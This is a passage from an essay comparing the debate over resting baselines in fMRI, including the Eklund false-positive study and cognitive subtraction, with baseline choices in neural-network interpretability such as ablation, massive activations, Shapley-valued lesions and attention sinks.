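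The argument from the brain's energy budget is weaker than the figures make it look, and Morcom and Fletcher's objection to it still holds after the reply. Energy use shows that intrinsic activity is extensive, but a small change in activity could still account for everything that distinguishes reading from listening.

The figures are better evidence against the idea that intrinsic activity is only daydreaming. Daydreaming is unlikely to use more energy than responding to a controlled task, which takes only a small share of the brain's energy. Most intrinsic activity must therefore be something else.

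Their other reason is that intrinsic activity is highly organised. While a person rests, the fMRI signal rises and falls slowly, over ten seconds or more, and regions in the same system, such as vision or movement, tend to fluctuate together. Researchers used to average these fluctuations away as noise. These shared patterns are similar from person to person and persist under general anaesthesia, so conscious thought can't be their only source.

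Buckner and Vincent (2007), in *Unrest at rest*, defended resting studies with similar evidence. They cited the default network's greater activity in passive conditions and the spontaneous fluctuations that distant regions share, even under anaesthesia. They suggested that this activity may help consolidate past experience and keep groups of nerve cells stable.

However, these two observations support different conclusions. The greater activity in passive conditions is a difference between two averages, so it depends on what people do in both conditions. Shared fluctuations don't depend on a baseline. If one region's signal goes 9, 11, 9, 11 and another's goes 4, 6, 4, 6, the two are perfectly correlated, and adding 100 to either wouldn't change the correlation. The anaesthesia result is therefore strong evidence that the brain has organised activity unrelated to conscious tasks. It doesn't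 show that the average level of activity at rest is a zero point, or explain why the default network is more active at rest.

Morcom and Fletcher's rejoinder, "Cognitive neuroscience: The case for design rather than default" (2007), appeared in the same issue of *NeuroImage*. Its subtitle was the position they had taken from the start. By then the practical disagreement was narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests. Raichle and Snyder agreed that designed tasks would remain useful and objected only to relying on them exclusively. The two sides still disagreed about whether resting scans could reveal how the brain works without the use of tasks to interpret them.

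### Resting scans as data with no effect

The status of rest became important for a different reason in 2016, when Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested how often standard fMRI software reports activations that aren't there. They needed scans known to contain no task effect, so they used resting scans from 499 healthy people. They invented task timings, analysed the scans as if the people had been following them, and counted how often the software found a significant effect.

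With the usual 5% error rate, about 50 in 1,000 such imaginary experiments should find an effect. One common method, which looks for large connected patches of activity, found effects far more often, in the worst cases in about 70% of analyses. A major cause was that noise at different points in the brain stays similar over longer distances than the software assumed, so large patches arise by chance more often than it allows for.

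Scott Slotnick objected in 2017 that resting scans contain activity in the default mode network, so some of the supposed false positives could be real brain activity. In that case the experiment would have overstated the error rates, and the standard corrections might work better than they seemed to.

Eklund's team replied that resting scans do contain a lot of structure, but so do scans recorded during tasks. The brain's spontaneous activity continues during a task and is part of the noise in a task analysis. When software reports this activity as a response to a task, it makes the kind of error the team wanted to count.

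The reply is convincing because the test works even if the brain is active, as long as that activity is unrelated to the invented timings. Suppose the imaginary task switches on and off every 20 seconds. A person's default network may happen to be more active during the "on" periods or the "off" periods, but nobody in the scanner knew the schedule, so these coincidences should average out across a group.

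A difference shared by everyone could still produce false positives, for example if people gradually relaxed during the scan and the schedule happened to follow that trend. But Eklund's team also compared two randomly assigned groups of people. Any shared trend would largely cancel in that comparison, just as the baseline does when researchers compare two tasks, yet some of the error rates were still well above 5%.

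Whether rest is a suitable baseline therefore depends on the purpose. Stark and Squire needed a condition in which the hippocampus was doing little, and rest did not provide one. Eklund's team needed scans with no true effect of a particular task, and resting scans meet that requirement even if the hippocampus is active throughout.

### How imagers use rest now

Clinical imagers still often subtract activity at rest from activity during a task, although specialists advise against it for many purposes. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* notes that many commercial protocols alternate task and rest. It describes rest as an uncontrolled state in which people consolidate memories and think in words, even in pauses as short as three seconds. Subtracting that activity can hide parts of the language network that are active during both rest and the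 task.

In one example from the recommendations, people make decisions about the meanings of words. The map of active areas changes visibly when only the control condition changes, from rest to a judgement about tones. The tone task requires listening, attention and a decision, so subtracting it removes the activity they produce from the map. People also have less opportunity to talk to themselves during the tone task than at rest. The recommendations therefore favour controls that match the parts of a task that aren't of interest, which applies the first premise of cognitive subtraction more carefully.

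Resting activity is now also studied in its own right. Callard and Margulies (2011), in *The Subject at Rest*, note that resting-state research has been credited with starting a paradigm shift in brain imaging. *From Anomalies to Essential Scientific Revolution?* considers a more modest interpretation, in which imagers have only come to understand the background of their signals better. Researchers can use resting scans without settling this, because many of their analyses measure how activity in different regions fluctuates together and don't subtract a resting baseline.

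These analyses still depend on what "rest" means. *Spontaneous Brain Activity in the Default Mode Network* reports that the network's spontaneous activity differed significantly between people resting with their eyes open and with their eyes closed. Several of its main regions also differed between a first and a second session with closed eyes. In Raichle's third group, the network's blood flow had not changed significantly when people opened their eyes, but average blood flow and the size of spontaneous fluctuations can change independently.

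The choice of resting condition affects comparisons between patients and healthy people. Some studies of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder have scanned people with their eyes open and other studies have scanned them with their eyes closed, so the results may differ for reasons unrelated to the disorder. The researchers recommend agreeing on a standard resting condition for clinical studies.

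## How far the comparison with brain imaging holds

Interpretability researchers often borrow ideas from neuroscience, and some discuss the parallel openly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablation as the counterpart of a lesion study, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the abilities lost after it is injured. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) looks for lessons in problems that brain researchers have already faced. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues find similar gaps in reasoning in both fields.

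These works mostly concern lesions and how to infer mechanisms from evidence. Extending the comparison to resting baselines is only an analogy, and it is useful only where ablation and attribution make the same assumptions as subtraction in brain imaging.

### Is there a neutral state?

Even *Searching for a baseline* (2001), Gusnard and Raichle's case for a resting baseline, allows that rest may involve a specific set of mental operations. Imagers who subtract rest, however, treat it as a "passive null condition", in the words of *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?* An output of zero is no more neutral in a neural network, since the neutral value for a component that always outputs 10 would be 10.

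Rest and zero fail as baselines in different ways, however. Every healthy brain enters a resting state, so the danger is that an imager subtracts thoughts nobody monitored. Zeroing is more like a sudden injury, because it may put the network in a state it never normally enters. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that the unfamiliar state alone may cause a drop in performance.

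The closest equivalent of a well-matched control task is a replacement value from a matched input. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, researchers picked the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores on one task, replaced their activations with those from an alternative run, and measured accuracy on other tasks. They compare the logic to that of neuropsychology, where damage to language areas can ruin a person's speech but spare formal reasoning. But an injury can only remove a region's activity, not replace it with the activity that a different sentence would have produced.

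A network also has no obvious resting state, because it computes nothing until it receives an input. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) use a varied collection of text as the equivalent of a resting scan in *Transformer Connectomics*, and stress that they are borrowing methods and making no biological claims. The activity this text produces is a sample of the model's ordinary computation, so it is a sensible source of averages for mean ablation but no more neutral than any other activity.

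The experiment uses the part of resting-state research that depends least on a baseline. The researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output in GPT-2 Small over 100,000 tokens, then grouped heads whose outputs rose and fell together. The groups partly matched the seven roles in the known circuit for indirect object identification. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.05 for a network with random weights and about 0.17 when the role labels were shuffled.

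Adding a constant to an fMRI signal doesn't change its correlations, but adding a constant vector to a head's output can change the correlations of the output's length. For example, an output that alternates between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) always has length 1, but adding a constant (10, 0) makes the length alternate between 11 and 9. Subtracting each head's average output before measuring the length would avoid this.

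### Do contributions add?

The residual stream exactly satisfies part of the assumption of pure insertion. If a researcher deletes a head's output, the stream at that point changes only by that vector.

The next normalisation step is less simple. Deleting LLaMA2-7B's massive activations makes the other entries of the rescaled vector roughly a hundred times larger, even though the output of the components that wrote those entries hasn't changed.

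Friston's factorial design works just as well on a network as on a brain, and costs far less. A researcher can ablate *A* alone, *B* alone, and then both, and check whether the two separate effects add up to the joint one. The effects often won't add up. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) examines such self-repair after whole layers are ablated, and also notes ablation's "appealing parallels" with neuroscience.

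Compensation can take longer in a brain. Hu and colleagues describe a region involved in zebra finch song. Suddenly silencing it disrupts singing immediately, but destroying it causes only a temporary loss. The sudden change upsets downstream circuits, which can later work without the region.

Ablation is normally a sudden removal, because the weights stay fixed and the network can't adapt. Massive activations show a similar contrast. Zeroing them ruins LLaMA2-7B's performance, yet Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that predicted equally well with far smaller activations. The parallel with the birds is loose, because the birds recovered from a loss, while those models learned without such large values from the start. Still, in both cases, a severe effect from sudden removal doesn't show that the ability requires the missing part.

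### Does size show importance?

In *The restless brain*, Raichle (2015) argues that the brain's work is mainly intrinsic and that this fits how the brain allocates its energy. Someone who finds an activation of 2,557 among values near 0.2 in a neural network may be tempted to make a similar argument.

High activity is better evidence of function in brains than in neural networks. Energy is scarce for an animal, so activity that uses a lot of it probably has some benefit, even if the amount doesn't reveal what the benefit is. A computer multiplies by 2,557 as easily as by 0.2. Weight decay slightly penalises large values during training, but nothing limits them as strongly as the need for food limits an animal's brain activity, and normalisation discards most of their size anyway. Size is also a poor guide to importance in practice, since zeroing massive activations ruined Mistral 7B's performance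 but didn't harm OPT-6.7B's.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested the link between activity and importance with a method from brain imaging. A localizer finds regions that respond more to a task than to a control. They contrasted 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about false photographs for social reasoning, and hard sums with easy ones for mathematics. In 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, they then zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1% or a random 1%.

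Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more damage than zeroing the others. On a collection of mathematics problems, zeroing the bottom units did significantly more damage than zeroing the top ones. The units found by the mathematics localizer also mattered more for social reasoning than those found by the social localizer.

Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader sets of stories and sums, but their experiment also uses two different baselines. A localizer compares a task with a control, so activity that is equal in both cancels out. Zeroing a unit removes that shared activity too. A unit with a huge constant value therefore may not rank high, even though zeroing it could severely impair the model. This mismatch may explain part of their result, since they studied the outputs of whole transformer blocks, where massive activations appear. Replacing each unit with its value on the control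 stories would have made the two baselines match.

### Lesions in a machine that engineers understand

Methods for interpreting brains and large networks are hard to judge because nobody knows the correct explanation of either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They used a simulation that reproduces every transistor, and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

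"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled the roughly 3,500 transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. It stopped two games in 200 cases and only one in 186.

Transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in an addition, that any program could use. For this reason, Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of those 186 transistors are "Donkey Kong transistors". A transistor that only one of the three games needs would probably matter to many other games.

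The same doubt applies to tests of whether a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani found neuron circuits that were fairly specific among six tasks, but a seventh task might need the same neurons.

The lesions also involved a choice of replacement value. Jonas and Kording describe removing transistors, but they forced each one's input high, which left it permanently on. If a transistor is already on whenever a game needs it, this lesion would do no harm however essential the transistor is, just as replacing a constant with its average does no harm. Forcing the transistors off could have produced a different list. The test also ended at the first frame, so a transistor that a game needs only later would look idle. The 1,565 transistors whose lesions were harmless therefore can't all be assumed to be idle.

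Recording activity was no more reliable than lesioning. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns, one pattern followed the clock, the signal that synchronizes the processor's steps. Every game needs the clock, but it doesn't help explain how any particular game works. The dominant direction in a language model's activations poses a similar problem for sparse autoencoders.

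Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if researchers could control exactly which code the chip was running. Researchers interpreting a neural network can come fairly close to this control by choosing two prompts that differ in a single detail.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, examined a different weakness, that of lesioning only one part at a time. They evolved a network of 19 neurons to play *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, yet removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did no harm.

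The neuron was the output for "no action". Its connection to itself inhibited it, and a connection from an input neuron excited it. Cutting these two connections had roughly the following effects.

| Connections cut | Result |
|---|---|
| None | plays normally |
| The neuron's connection to itself | chooses "no action" too often and scores badly |
| The exciting input | plays normally |
| Both | plays normally |

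Fakhar and Hilgetag scored each part by its Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing it over many combinations of other removals. In a simplified case with only these two connections, normal play scores 1 and the failure scores 0. Cutting the self-connection lowers the score by 1 if the exciting input is intact and has no effect if it isn't, so the self-connection's Shapley value is ½. Cutting the exciting input has no effect if the self-connection is intact and raises the score by 1 if it is missing, so the input's value is −½. Single lesions would have given them values of 1 and 0, and would not have shown that the exciting input causes the failure.

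The method takes a lot of computation, because *N* parts have 2<sup>*N*</sup> combinations. The number is 524,288 for 19 neurons and has 309 digits for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers have to sample the combinations. The scores also don't reveal a mechanism. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the mechanism in this case by looking at what the neurons did during the game.

### What interpreters can do that imagers can't

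A researcher studying a neural network can run it twice on the same input, change one component in the second run, and attribute the whole difference between the runs to that change. A researcher imaging a brain never sees the same brain state twice and has to average over many noisy trials. Hanna and colleagues note that causal evidence from people comes mainly from brain damage and from magnetic stimulation, which is coarse. Researchers can control individual neurons more precisely with light, but only in animals.

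Researchers interpreting neural networks can also read activations directly, on a scale with a true zero, whereas ordinary fMRI measures only differences. This doesn't settle the question of the baseline, because researchers can know that an activation is 2,557 without knowing what later layers would do with any other value. Better scanners alone wouldn't have ended the dispute over rest in brain imaging either.

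Replacement experiments, such as mean ablation, can test whether a network's performance on a task depends on a particular activity. Stark and Squire couldn't run an equivalent experiment, in which they held the hippocampus at an average level of activity to see whether memory survived.

Because the weights are known, an interpreter can also trace which later components respond to a constant, or move the constant into those components' weights and check that the model behaves as before. But complete access doesn't guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording had the full wiring diagram of their chip and could record every transistor, yet standard methods gave them little insight into how it works.

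### Attention sinks and the default mode network

Attention sinks in a transformer seem similar to the brain's default mode network. A head gives its sink more attention when it has nothing to add, and the default mode network is more active when a person has no task. Researchers also found both while looking for something else.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) come close to this idea in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*. They isolate the part of a head's attention pattern that doesn't depend on the input, and call it functionally analogous to the brain's intrinsic networks, which include the default mode network. They describe 62,480 heads from 151 models by five properties of their connections, such as how tightly the connections cluster, and compare each head with seven brain networks.

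The method compares the shapes of connection patterns, and two networks with similar patterns can do unrelated things. It also separates the default mode network only weakly from the other six brain networks, since a single dimension accounts for 83% of the variation in the seven similarity scores. The comparison concerns attention patterns in general rather than attention sinks specifically.

The comparison between attention sinks and the brain's default mode network fails first on activity. A sink is a token, and the head attending to it is the part that idles. A dormant head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, whereas the core of the default mode network uses much more oxygen at rest than the brain's average. A brain region that goes quiet when it isn't needed would be a better match for a dormant head.

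In brain imaging, rest applies to the whole person and lasts for seconds or minutes, whereas an attention head can be idle on one word and active on the next. Other heads can be active while that one is idle, and some are always at work while the model is running.

The activity also differs in content. People at rest remember and plan, while the BOS token's value vectors are the same for every text. Punctuation marks are a partial exception. *Attention Sinks* notes that which of them become sinks depends on the prompt. They can also hold information about the text before them, but that information comes from the input, whereas a resting brain produces much of its activity by itself.

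Massive activations are a somewhat better counterpart to the brain's continuous activity. They are present whatever the task, and many models fail without them. But the models work just as well when these activations are replaced with their averages. Nobody can try that replacement in a brain, but the organised fluctuations in its activity suggest that an average would be a poor substitute.
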